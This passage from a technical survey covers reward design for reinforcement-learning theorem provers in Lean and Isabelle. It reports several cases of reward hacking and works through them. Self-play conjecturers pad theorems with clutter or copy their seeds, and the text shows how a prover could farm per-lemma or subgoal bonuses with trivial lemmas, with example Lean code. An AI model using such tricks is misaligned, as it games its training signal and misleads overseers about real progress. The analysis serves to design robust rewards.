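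The matchmaker assigned AlphaProof to disprove the statement in half of the attempts. A disproof removes a false statement from the pool and is itself a valid proof to learn from. Disproving also helped at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where several problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted 99% of the wrong ones for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third. However, when a theorem is true, the half of the attempts spent trying to disprove it cannot succeed.

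Testing negations does not catch statements whose hypotheses contradict each other. For example, "If x > 2 and x < 1, then x = 7" is true because no x satisfies both hypotheses, so its negation has no proof. Hubert and colleagues found and corrected such statements in the original MiniF2F test set. A designer can look for them by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.

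### Training on variants of a single problem

For each target problem that ordinary search failed to solve, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaProof on variants of that problem. Gemini, prompted with examples from a set of 791 problem–variant pairs, wrote simplifications, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. A program added variants with altered hypotheses or goals. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembled the target's, were used to generate more variants in up to 15 rounds. This produced hundreds of thousands of distinct statements per target. The copy then trained on the variants and the target with the usual reinforcement learning until it proved the target.

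| Method and average computing time per problem | Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the variants, because the last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second and the table has no run of plain search at that budget. Between the first two rows, 360 times more search added about 11 points. If that trend continued, another factor of 1,000 would add 12 to 14 points, compared with the 15 to 17 gained with training on variants. But returns from search may well diminish, and Hubert and colleagues say the method often proves theorems that search alone can't. At the 2024 Olympiad, each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three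 days of this training.

Gemini received no reward for the variants it wrote, so it had no incentive to write strange ones. Like filtering, this method gives the prover no new way to earn reward.

### Self-play between a conjecturer and a prover

A fixed generator has a drawback, which is that the prover may master everything it tends to produce. In self-play, the generator learns too. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained a conjecturer, which proposes new theorems, alongside a prover that attempts them. The prover learns by ordinary expert iteration. The conjecturer trains on its own earlier conjectures c, which *STP* selects by a rule of this form:

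$$w(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 < \hat p(c) \le \tau \text{ and } c \text{ passes the elegance filters} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here p̂(c) is the current prover's success rate on c, and τ is a low cutoff. So the conjecturer learns to write theorems that the prover can only just prove, and these have to become harder as the prover improves.

During training, which generated 51.3 billion tokens, the Lean version proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of machine-translated problems, compared with the previous best of 13.1% from expert iteration. With 3,200 attempts per theorem, the final model proved 65.0% of MiniF2F's test problems, 23.9% of ProofNet's and 8 of 644 in PutnamBench. Later provers have far surpassed these scores, but the comparison with expert iteration is still informative because *STP* also shows that its method proves many more theorems per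 generated proof.

Later work has applied the idea to stronger provers and to other fields. *GAR* (Wang, 2026) trained a problem generator together with existing provers, which raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's pass@32 on ProofNet from 22.58% to 25.81%. On MiniF2F, the average gain for two provers was 4.2% in relative terms, which is less than 4.2 percentage points. *Propose, Solve, Verify* applies a similar loop to programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness.

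*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* gives its conjecturer a graded reward. For each target theorem that the prover has not yet solved, the conjecturer writes a simpler related theorem, and the prover makes eight attempts at it. If a share s of them succeed, the reward is

$$R = (1-s)\cdot\rho$$

where ρ is a quality score from a third model, the Guide. The reward is zero if s = 0 or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. The 7-billion-parameter prover eventually solved more of the 3,323 targets than a 671-billion-parameter relative did in four attempts each. That comparison flatters the smaller model, which had trained on those same theorems for millions of attempts. The comparison with reinforcement learning on the targets alone is fairer. There, a curve fitted to the results puts the eventual share of solved targets 7% higher with self-play.

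Self-play also depends on the prover keeping some variety in its proofs. When *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* trained the prover with CISPO, the prover's output became nearly deterministic, and it proved almost every conjecture on either all of its attempts or none. The conjecturer gets no reward for such conjectures, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than CISPO without self-play.

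### How a conjecturer earns reward for worthless theorems

A conjecturer rewarded for "hard but provable" statements can earn the reward without helping the prover. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that the conjecturer and prover have cooperative roles. In chess, an opponent punishes bad play, but nothing in the basic conjecturer-prover loop penalizes a pointless theorem as long as the prover sometimes proves it.

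The arithmetic shows what the conjecturer aims for. Leaving out the Guide and the 30% rule, the expected reward for a theorem with success chance p and k attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-s)\,\mathbf{1}(s>0)\big] = 1 - p - (1-p)^k$$

With eight attempts this peaks at p ≈ 26%, and with 32 attempts at p ≈ 11%. The formula contains nothing about the theorem except p, so any trick that lowers p to that level pays as well as real mathematical depth. Here is an invented example:

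```lean
theorem plain (x : ℝ) (hx : x ≥ 2) : x ^ 2 ≥ 4 := by
  nlinarith

theorem cluttered (x y : ℝ) (hx : x ≥ 2) (hy : y ^ 2 = 9) :
    (x ^ 3 = 7 ∧ y = 3) ∨ x ^ 2 ≥ 4 ∨ x + y < -5 := by
  right; left; nlinarith
```

The second theorem has the same content as the first, plus an irrelevant hypothesis and two distracting alternatives. A prover is more likely to fail on it, so the conjecturer may receive a higher reward for it.

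Conjecturers drift in this direction in practice. When *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* removed the Guide, over 80% of the conjectures eventually had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. The prover had many more solvable problems to train on than with the Guide, yet it solved fewer targets, so the number of solvable training problems was a misleading measure of progress.

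The Guide is a frozen copy of the starting model that gives high scores to conjectures that are relevant to the target and have a simple conclusion and no redundant hypotheses. The researchers developed its instructions by reading conjectures from a long trial run and adding criteria against the flaws they found, so it protects mainly against flaws they had already seen. With the Guide, the conjectures' length and share of "or" conclusions stayed close to those of the targets. The Guide had a smaller effect on the share of targets solved. The fitted long-run share was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and the fits vary by about 1.1 points, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

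Relevance to the targets seems to matter more than neatness. In another test, the conjecturer saw no target theorem and had no Guide. It still produced many difficult, provable statements, but the prover solved no more targets than it did without self-play. A frozen conjecturer that saw the targets helped until the prover had mastered most of its conjectures. Training the conjecturer without the Guide worked better than freezing it, so even a partly gamed reward helped in this experiment. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes a related weakness in STP, whose conjectures tend to concentrate on certain topics even when the seed statements are diverse.

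*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward usefulness directly, since a prover can learn different things from two theorems with the same success rate. Let g be the gradient of the prover's loss on a valid proof of the conjecture, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on a reference proof. A small training step of size η on the conjecture's proof lowers the loss on the reference proof by about η⟨g, g_ref⟩, which is η times the inner product of the two gradients. The conjecturer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it can't increase its reward just by making g larger.

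In the Lean experiments, the reference was the prover's own proof of a solved theorem, which the conjecturer also saw as its seed. A copy of the seed with new names has almost the same proof and almost the same gradient, so it scores close to the maximum. The conjecturer found this shortcut. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies of their seeds, while a conjecturer with the plain 1 − s reward copied less than 1% of the time. The remedy was a novelty factor:

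$$R = \cos(g, g_{\mathrm{ref}})\,(1 - J)$$

J is the number of distinct tokens shared by the conjecture and its seed, divided by the number that appear in either. The factor reduced copying to below 0.5% for most of the run.

The effect on the prover was modest. After 150 iterations, it had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets with the combined reward, against 2,010 with the 1 − s reward. *CompassPlay* emphasizes that the combined reward needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to reach the other method's final total, but progress is slow late in training, so a small lead in theorems can look like a large saving in time. Over most of training, the combined reward averaged 13.6 more solved targets than the 1 − s reward, while novelty alone averaged 7.9 fewer. Each method had only one run, and even the version that mostly copied its seeds averaged 3.1 more, which suggests that differences of this size may be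 mostly noise.

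## Giving credit for proved subgoals and lemmas

Suppose a prover splits a hard theorem into five lemmas, derives the theorem from them and proves four of the five. The whole attempt earns zero because the fifth lemma is unproved. But the kernel can check each of the four proofs separately, which makes lemmas an attractive basis for partial credit. The weakness of this approach is that a lemma can be true without helping to prove the theorem.

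A designer can reward this work in three ways. A per-lemma bonus adds a fixed amount to the whole attempt's reward for each lemma proved. Separate training treats each proved lemma as a separate theorem with its own final reward. A plan reward goes to attempts that contain all the lemmas the prover planned to use, in the hope that it will succeed more often if it follows its plans. Each method reinforces different parts of the attempt. The table assumes that the other attempts in the group proved no lemmas and departed from their plans.

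| Part of the attempt | Per-lemma bonus | Separate training | Plan reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of the four lemmas | more likely | more likely | more likely |
| Failed proof of the fifth lemma | more likely | no change | more likely |
| Derivation of the theorem from the five lemmas | more likely | little or no change | more likely |

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so the bonus and the plan reward also reinforce the mistakes in the fifth lemma's proof. Separate training keeps these rewards from reinforcing those mistakes.

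### A reward for every node of a proof tree

Dong and colleagues built separate training into ProD-RL, a system for Isabelle. Its model writes conditional proofs, which are ordinary Isabelle proofs that can also state new lemmas and use them before proving them. The model then attempts each lemma separately. These proofs can introduce further lemmas, so the theorem and its lemmas form a tree. In one example, the theorem gives the size of a set A after adding an element x. The model proposed one lemma for the case where x is already in A and another for the case where it is not, then combined them with a single line of simplification.

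Each node of the tree is a statement with its conditional proof. A node is locally correct if Isabelle accepts the proof when the proposed lemmas are assumed, which the software tests by putting `sorry` in place of the lemmas' own proofs. It is globally correct if, in addition, every lemma it relies on has a globally correct proof, possibly from a different attempt. In the example with five lemmas, the theorem's node is locally but not globally correct, the four proved lemmas are both, and the fifth is neither.

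Each round of training then has four steps.

1. The model writes proof trees for 5,000 random theorems. The software forces it to propose lemmas for the half of the batch where it was most inclined to do so. Whenever the model proposes lemmas, it also writes a direct proof without them.
2. Isabelle checks each node for local correctness, and two filters remove worthless lemmas. If a lemma directly implies the theorem, for example by repeating it, the software discards the whole example. If the proof still works without any reference to a lemma, the software deletes that lemma from the proof.
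3. Each globally correct node gets a reward of 1 and every other node gets 0, even if the theorem at the root remains unproved.
4. The model trains on the nodes, each with a weight w.

For a locally correct node whose proof has length h and proposes lemmas l₁ to l_k, the weight is

$$w = \gamma^{h}\prod_{i=1}^{k} V(l_i)$$

and for any other node it is zero. The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, so shorter proofs count for more. V(l) is a second model's estimate of the chance that the prover can prove l, learned from the rewards in step 3. A lemma with a direct proof has weight γ^h. If V is 0.9 for four lemmas and 0.1 for the fifth, the product for the theorem's node is about 0.07, so a sound derivation that rests on one doubtful lemma gets a little credit.

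Multiplying the estimates removes the incentive to pad a proof with trivial lemmas. No V exceeds 1, so an extra lemma can never raise a proof's weight. Fifteen trivial lemmas, each with V = 0.99, would multiply the weight by 0.86, and stating them would also make the proof longer.

The first filter is necessary to stop the prover from restating the theorem as a lemma. If the prover has a chance p of proving the theorem directly, direct attempts have an average weight of about p·γ^h. A proof that only cites a copy of the theorem as its lemma is always locally correct, and its weight is V(theorem), which is about p, times a length factor close to 1. Without the filter, copying the statement would be rewarded at least as well as trying to prove it.

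Dong and colleagues tested the result on theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle theories. The main test set has about 4,300 theorems, and a second set has about 2,000 from theories submitted after the base model's training cutoff. The table gives pass@16.

| Training | Main test set | Later theories |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no lemma proposals | 43.4% | 39.4% |
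| The same, then reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 37.7% |
| Supervised, with lemma proposals | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (ProD-RL) | 45.5% | 39.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped only when the model could propose lemmas. ProD-RL gained 4.7 points on the main set and 3.0 on the later theories, but part of that gain only recovered what the supervised model had lost by learning to propose lemmas. Compared with the better supervised model, which was not trained to propose them, ProD-RL scored 2.1 points higher on the main set and 0.1 higher on the later theories, or about two theorems. With 64 attempts, it proved 39.3% of MiniF2F's test problems, slightly fewer than that model's 40.6%. Dong and colleagues suggest that such problems may not need a hierarchy of lemmas.

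The gains probably come from the extra training material. New lemmas made up 37.7% of the replay buffer, the store of examples on which the model trains. Some of them may not be very new, because the model sometimes rephrased a lemma from its training data, for instance by writing a hypothesis in different syntax. Others were new but didn't help prove the theorem that prompted them. For example, in a failed attempt to show that the shortest path from a vertex to itself has length 0, the model proved that no path between two vertices is shorter than the shortest one, and ProD-RL still trained on that lemma.

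Most of the improvement was on shallow theorems, whose human-written proof trees have a depth of at most 2. On deeper theorems, both models had low success rates and lemma proposals made no significant difference. This is disappointing because partial credit ought to matter most for deep proofs. The proposed lemmas rarely involved complex ideas, and a lemma produces a reward only if the current model can already prove it.

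*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports more encouraging results. It found that reinforcement learning can train a policy to decompose proofs, and that proving by lemmas helps training get past plateaus, partly because the lemmas provide new training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter models were more sample-efficient than whole-proof provers.

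A likely reason is that a prover that writes the whole proof at once has to get every lemma right in the same attempt, while one that works lemma by lemma can retry each separately. This helps only once the prover has the right lemmas, and finding them is often the hard part.

### Rewarding a proof for following its plan

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the model first reasons in ordinary language and breaks the theorem into lemmas. It then writes a Lean proof in which each lemma should appear as a `have` statement, which introduces an intermediate claim. During reinforcement learning, the proofs often departed from the plan. The team therefore kept the main pass-or-fail reward but added, in the early steps of training, a consistency reward that penalized a proof for leaving out any planned lemma. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems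 that need many steps.

A consistency reward does not measure whether the plan is good. Because the model writes both the plan and the proof, it can earn the reward by planning less, for example by proposing only one trivial lemma. The reward can also discourage valid proofs that depart from the plan to take a shortcut. Both problems should grow the longer the reward applies, which is a good reason to use it only at the start of training.

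Ren and colleagues also trained their prover on each subgoal as a separate theorem, both with and without the earlier subgoals as hypotheses. A subgoal is usually easier to prove with these hypotheses, because without them the prover has to do more of the proof itself.

*Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a weaker kind of plan reward. A formatting penalty encourages the model to state and prove some lemmas before the main theorem, but does not specify which ones. The rest of the reward is pass-or-fail.

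### Subgoals that the prover sets for itself

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Bourbaki*, put the bonus for subgoals into the objective itself. Their prover works one tactic at a time and can add a new subgoal at any point. The newest subgoal becomes the current one until the prover solves it. The objective is to maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t, g_0) + \lambda\,R(s_t, g_t)\big)$$

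where g₀ is the theorem, g_t is the current subgoal, and R is 1 when the proof state s_t solves the goal and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the value of a subgoal relative to the theorem.

Zimmer and colleagues used this idea only to guide search, not to train a model. The search favoured proof states according to their depth and the number of subgoals solved so far. With 128 samples per problem, it raised the number of PutnamBench problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 15 to 23 of 658. With two base models and 512 samples per problem, the search solved 26. The search can waste effort on subgoals that are irrelevant to the theorem, but the models stay fixed, so they cannot learn to produce more of them.

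Training on the objective would be riskier. Let γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, and suppose an episode ends when the prover proves the theorem. A prover that does so at step 20 without any subgoals earns 0.82. A prover that never finishes, but solves a trivial subgoal on every odd step after setting it one step earlier, earns about 5. A step limit reduces this total but does not remove the incentive to delay.

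*TacticZero* (2021), an earlier system for the proof assistant HOL4, did train on rewards of this kind. The agent earned 0.1 for a step that created new subgoals and 0.2 for solving one, and lost 0.1 for any other step. It earned 5 or 15 for a complete proof, depending on the theorem's difficulty, and lost 5 for a failed attempt. According to the paper, this last penalty is meant to discourage progress that does not lead to a proof. The penalty widens the gap between success and failure, but it is the same for every failed attempt, so the failure with the most such progress still scores highest among failures.

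### Fifteen trivial lemmas

The per-lemma bonus is the easiest of these rewards to game. Let a valid proof of the theorem earn 1 and each proved lemma earn 0.1. A prover that cannot prove the theorem can write this instead:

```lean
lemma t1 : 1 + 1 = 2 := by norm_num
lemma t2 : 1 + 2 = 3 := by norm_num
-- and so on, up to
lemma t15 : 1 + 15 = 16 := by norm_num
```

The tactic `norm_num` does arithmetic with explicit numbers. Lean accepts all fifteen lemmas, so the attempt earns 1.5 without touching the theorem. A direct proof of the theorem earns 1, and the honest attempt with four of five lemmas earns 0.4. In a group of eight attempts, GRPO would turn the rewards into these advantages:

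| Attempt | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus | Advantage without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof, no lemmas | 1 | +1.24 | +2.65 |
| Failure with fifteen trivial lemmas | 1.5 | +2.14 | −0.38 |
| Each of six other failures | 0 | −0.56 | −0.38 |

The bonus more than halves the push towards the valid proof and gives the strongest push in the group to the failed attempt padded with trivial lemmas. A prover could earn more, 2.5, by proving the theorem and adding the trivial lemmas. But if it proves the theorem only once in a thousand attempts, the reward for the proof averages 0.001 per attempt, while the padding earns 1.5 every time.

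Shrinking the bonus solves only part of the problem. At 0.01 per lemma, the padding earns 0.15, so a valid proof again ranks first. But most groups on a hard theorem contain no valid proof, and in those groups the size of the bonus makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in a group of 32 contains trivial lemmas and the other 31 earn nothing, that attempt's advantage is +5.57 at any bonus, the same as a lone valid proof gets under a pass-or-fail reward.

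### What each repair misses

The table applies four restrictions on the bonus, one at a time, to six attempts that all fail to prove the theorem. "Used" means the derivation of the theorem needs the lemma. The difficulty threshold excludes lemmas that the prover proves more than half the time. The cap limits the total bonus to 0.5.

| Attempt | No restriction | Used | Difficulty threshold | No duplicates | Cap |
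|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sum fifteen times | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fifteen different sums | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Fifteen trivial steps in a chain, all used | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Four hard lemmas on an unrelated topic | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Theorem proved for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with n ≥ 5 left as an unproved lemma | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Four substantial lemmas, with a routine fifth left unproved | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

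The last two rows are the same in every column, assuming that the four proved lemmas in each are hard enough to pass the threshold. In both, the prover has proved four of five lemmas, and the derivation uses all five. But the attempt in the last row is nearly finished, while in the one above it, all the difficulty remains in the fifth lemma. Applying all four restrictions together does not distinguish them. ProD-RL's filter against restatements would not remove the lemma for n ≥ 5 either, because that lemma does not directly imply the theorem for smaller n. Banning splits between small and large n would be too strict, because many legitimate proofs treat small cases separately.

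The other cases also show what each restriction requires. Use in the final proof cannot mean use in a complete, valid proof, or the bonus would arrive only when the final reward does and the signal would be as sparse as before. The practical version is local correctness, where the derivation must work if Lean assumes the unproved lemmas. Looking for the lemmas' names in the derivation is too weak a test. To illustrate its format, *Seed-Prover* includes a toy proof of 1 + 2 = 3 that passes two lemmas to `linarith`, which needs neither. ProD-RL's deletion test would remove both, but it does not catch a chain like this one:

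```lean
lemma s1 (x : ℝ) (h : x ≥ 2) : x + 1 ≥ 3 := by linarith
lemma s2 (x : ℝ) (h : x + 1 ≥ 3) : x + 2 ≥ 4 := by linarith
lemma s3 (x : ℝ) (h : x + 2 ≥ 4) : x + 3 ≥ 5 := by linarith

theorem target (x : ℝ) (h : x ≥ 2) : x + 3 ≥ 5 :=
  s3 x (s2 x (s1 x h))
```

Deleting any of the three lemmas breaks the proof, although a single `linarith` would prove the theorem. The prover can build such a chain of any length and insert it into the proof of a harder theorem.

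A difficulty threshold stops the chain but needs an estimate of how often the prover proves each lemma. With eight attempts at each of five lemmas, scoring one proof takes 40 extra attempts. The prover can also make a lemma harder by adding irrelevant clutter, as the conjecturers in self-play did. More fundamentally, a good decomposition turns a hard theorem into easy lemmas, and a strict threshold would give no reward for them.

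*Seed-Prover* uses difficulty to choose lemmas, but only during search. For its hardest problems, it collects several thousand proved lemmas and ranks them by how rarely the prover proves them, how relevant a language model judges them to be to the problem, and how long their proofs are. It removes unrelated lemmas and those with short proofs. Lemmas that the prover rarely proved were often crucial to the final proof. If the same ranking were used as a training reward, it would encourage needlessly long proofs and statements that only look relevant to the language model.

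Deduplication depends on what counts as the same lemma. Comparing text removes exact copies, but not the fifteen different sums or the rephrasings that Dong and colleagues found. A stricter filter could reject any lemma that follows in one step from an earlier one, though it would also reject some useful special cases. (Systems that keep lemmas across theorems face the same problem on a larger scale.)

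Capping partial credit below 1 ensures that a valid proof always receives more reward than a failed attempt, but it does not help within groups where every attempt fails. In such a group, an attempt that proves five trivial lemmas receives 0.5, while a genuine attempt receives 0.4. Rewarding the share of lemmas proved instead of the number does not help either, because an attempt can prove fifteen trivial lemmas, leave the whole difficulty in an unproved sixteenth, and still have a share of 94%.

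### Measuring how much difficulty remains

The two attempts that no restriction could distinguish differ in how hard the remaining lemma is, so a reward that distinguishes them has to compare the hardest lemma with the original theorem. Two recent systems try to make this comparison, and both score the decomposition before its lemmas are proved.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* trains a separate sketch model, which turns a proof in ordinary language into a Lean outline with `sorry` in place of the lemmas' proofs. The paper's standard is that the lemmas should be true and the hardest of them strictly easier than the theorem. The sketch model earns +1 if the outline has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and scores at least 0.7 with a language model acting as judge. Otherwise it earns −1. The judge considers, among other things, whether the outline reduces the difficulty, and a single false lemma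 is enough for rejection. The split into n = 1 to 4 and n ≥ 5 has enough lemmas and would pass Lean's check, so only the judge could reject it. Training may also teach the sketch model to write outlines that the judge overrates. The damage is limited because the model that proves the lemmas earns +1 only for a valid proof and −1 otherwise, so a bad outline can waste proving time without earning that model a reward.

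Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, replace the judge's view of difficulty with a formula. Their system proves in Lean that computer programs meet their specifications. For a theorem G and proposed lemmas L₁ to L_k, the score is

$$S = v\cdot\max\!\left(1-\frac{\bar d}{d(G)},\,0\right),\qquad \bar d = T\log\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{d(L_i)/T}$$

The factor v is 1 if the decomposition passes two tests and 0 otherwise. Lean must accept a derivation of G that explicitly uses every lemma, and random testing must find no counterexample to any lemma. The second test matters because a false lemma can make the derivation easy. On three benchmarks, random testing refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of runs.

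The function d counts the operators in a statement, such as "and", "for all", + and =. The quantity d̄ is a smooth maximum, so the score depends mainly on the largest lemma. The constant T controls the smoothing. In an example from the paper, the theorem has 18 operators and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, d̄ is 8.3 and S is 0.54. Adding the fifteen sums, which have two operators each, would lower S very slightly even if the derivation invoked them all.

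The formula also handles the split at n = 5. The lemma "for all n ≥ 5" has as many operators as the theorem "for all n ≥ 1", so d̄ is at least d(G) and the score is zero. The formula does less well when a lemma is shorter than the theorem but just as hard. By a hand count that leaves out quantifiers and implications, the cluttered theorem in the discussion of self-play has 14 operators, and the plain version of the same mathematics has 3. A decomposition that offers the plain version as its only lemma would score 0.79. Removing clutter is useful, but that score is too high for a step that does none of the mathematics. Li and colleagues list syntactic counting among their method's limitations.

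As evidence for the score, they report results for a version of it on Verina, a set of 189 verification tasks. About 90% of the time, a randomly chosen problem that their system proved had a better score than a randomly chosen one that it did not prove. But this compares different problems, and an easy problem may have simple lemmas and also be easy to prove. The result therefore does not establish that the score picks the better of two decompositions of the same theorem.

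Li and colleagues used this score as the GRPO reward for the model's decompositions, but trained the model to prove lemmas by having it imitate successful proofs. When they simply merged the graded score with a pass-or-fail reward for proofs, the score dominated the updates and the model's proving ability stagnated.

The trained system proved 62% of 427 tasks, but reinforcement learning contributed little of that. On Verina, with equal search budgets, it added 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points to the supervised model's success rate. With 32 runs per task, the rate rose from 66.1% to 68.8%, or about five more tasks, and Li and colleagues caution that a single training run cannot show statistical significance. Decomposition made a much larger difference. Gemini 3 Flash proved 19.6% of the tasks when it wrote whole proofs and 54.4% when it proved lemmas that GPT-5.2 Pro had proposed.

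## Turning error messages and repair attempts into graded rewards

When a prover that proposes no lemmas fails, Lean's log of each step in the script still records its partial progress. Using this log for rewards requires almost no extra computation, since Lean produces it while checking the proof. A designer can use the log to score individual tactics, or give it to the prover as input and reward a successful second attempt.

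### What Lean reports about a failed proof

From a failed script, a training program can extract:

- the place of each error, as a line or character position;
- the kind of error, such as a syntax error, an unknown name, a type mismatch or a failed tactic;
- the tactics that ran, with the proof state before and after each;
- the goals that remained open.

In an example from *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a prover tried to show that an irrational number times a nonzero rational number y is irrational. Lean reported a type mismatch at line 24 because the prover had supplied the fact that y ≠ 0 with y converted to a real number, but the library lemma needed y as a rational. On the next attempt, the prover supplied the original hypothesis and the proof passed.

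Such a message shows exactly where checking failed, but the mistake may lie much earlier. In `product_form`, for example, the first line `use a, b` leads to a dead end, but the first error comes only at the last step. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) created broken proofs by making small changes to valid ones. When they swapped one library theorem for a similar one, the error sometimes appeared far from the swap.

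If a tactic runs without error, we know only that the old goal follows from the new ones, which may be unprovable or no easier to prove.

*Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards that depend only on the result of the next proof step. At each proof state in a set of human-written proofs, the stepwise prover ReProver proposed eight tactics, and Lean ran each one. In one version of the training, the prover learned only to prefer tactics that ran without error to tactics that failed. The share of its proposals that ran without error rose from 40.8% to 44.8%, but the share of test theorems it proved fell from 52.8% to 50.9%.

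Another version also counted goals. A tactic that changed the number of open goals from n to m earned 2 ln(1 + e^((n−m)/2)), and a rejected tactic earned nothing:

| Effect of the tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lean rejects it | 0 |
| Splits one goal into two | 0.95 |
| Leaves the number of goals unchanged | 1.39 |
| Closes one goal | 1.95 |

This raised the share of tactics that ran by ten points, to 51.0%, and the share of theorems proved by about half a point, to 53.2%. The paper gives no error bars. The second version also used GRPO instead of direct preference optimization, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of counting goals. Oddly, in `product_form`, the reward would give 0.95 to the necessary `constructor` and 1.39 to a tactic that merely rewrote the goal in another form.

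### Scoring every tactic in a proof

At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Kim and Yun presented a method that combines tactic scores with the final reward. The calculation for each theorem has four steps.

1. The policy writes four proofs, and Lean checks each one. A valid proof earns 1 and a failed proof 0. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage for every token, as usual.
2. The software sorts each proof's tactics by position and scores them. In a valid proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05. The tactic with the error and everything after it score −0.10, even if Lean found no fault in some of the later tactics.
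3. The software subtracts the group's success rate from each score. This baseline makes failures cost more on theorems that the policy usually proves.
4. It adds the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token only. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `constructor`, which largely determines what the step does.

For token t of proof i, the combined advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \hat A_i + \mathbf{1}[\,t \text{ begins tactic } j\,]\,\big(\varphi_{ij} - \bar g\big)$$

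where Â is the ordinary GRPO advantage, φ is the tactic's score and ḡ is the group's success rate.

The rule that everything after the first error counts as failed reflects the policy's left-to-right generation, in which each later tactic continues a script that is already broken. But the rule can be too harsh. If a proof splits into two separate cases and the first contains an error, Lean can still check the second, but all the tactics in the second case get the lower score.

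Suppose that one of the four proofs is valid. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433.

| Tactic | Advantage from the final reward | Advantage from the tactic score | Total on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the valid proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

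The remaining tokens get only the advantage from the final reward. Lean's error location changes the total for a failed tactic by only 0.05, or about 6%. Most of the added signal rewards tactic names more strongly in valid proofs and penalizes them more strongly in failed ones. A correct early step in a failed proof still gets a clear penalty, so the method only slightly reduces the problem of penalizing a whole proof for one mistake.

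### When all four proofs fail

If no proof in a group is valid, the advantages from the final reward are all zero. The success rate is also zero, so the tactic scores apply unchanged, at −0.05 before the error and −0.10 from the error onward. Such groups are common on hard theorems. The tactic scores are their only reward signal, so any flaw in the scores matters most in these groups.

Negative scores look like a safeguard against padding, since each extra tactic adds a penalty. They might then favour short failures, with the prover giving up at once to avoid further penalties. But Kim and Yun's loss divides each proof's total by its length in tokens, which changes the comparison. Here are three failed attempts, assuming ten tokens per tactic:

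| Attempt | Sum of tactic scores | Sum divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the only tactic | −0.10 | −0.0100 |
| Nine tactics that run, then an error | −0.55 | −0.0055 |
| The same, with 30 harmless tactics added before the error | −2.05 | −0.0051 |

Giving up immediately has the best sum and padding has the worst. Dividing the sums by length reverses this order, although padding gains very little and no failed attempt can reach zero.

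Each score affects only the first token of its own tactic, not the choices that led there, so training does not exactly maximize either column. The update at each point depends on how the available options compare. Suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between a tactic that runs and one that fails. Their average score is −0.075, with the first 0.025 above it and the second 0.025 below. Raising one probability lowers the other, so on average the update favours the tactic that runs, even though its score is negative. Subtracting a constant from both scores would not change this. Negative scores therefore do not stop a policy from preferring a harmless tactic to a necessary one that often fails.

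Tactic scores affect the choice between writing another tactic and ending the script. Ending has no tactic score, so in a group where every attempt failed, it is favored over writing a tactic that scores −0.05. Dividing by length works against this because it weakens every penalty in a longer script. In valid proofs, each tactic gets a positive score, which could encourage unnecessary steps. None of these effects was visible in Kim and Yun's experiments, where average proof length stayed stable with the final reward alone, with tactic scores alone and with both.

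### Gains of one to three points

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 examples from *STP*'s data, with a 15-second limit on each Lean check, the best of the limits they compared. Training took less than a day on four GPUs. The table gives results for STP-Lean in percent, with standard deviations. Each variant in the lower rows changes one feature of the full method.

| Training | MiniF2F, pass@32 | MiniF2F, pass@64 | ProofNet, pass@32 | ProofNet, pass@64 |
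|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0.0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
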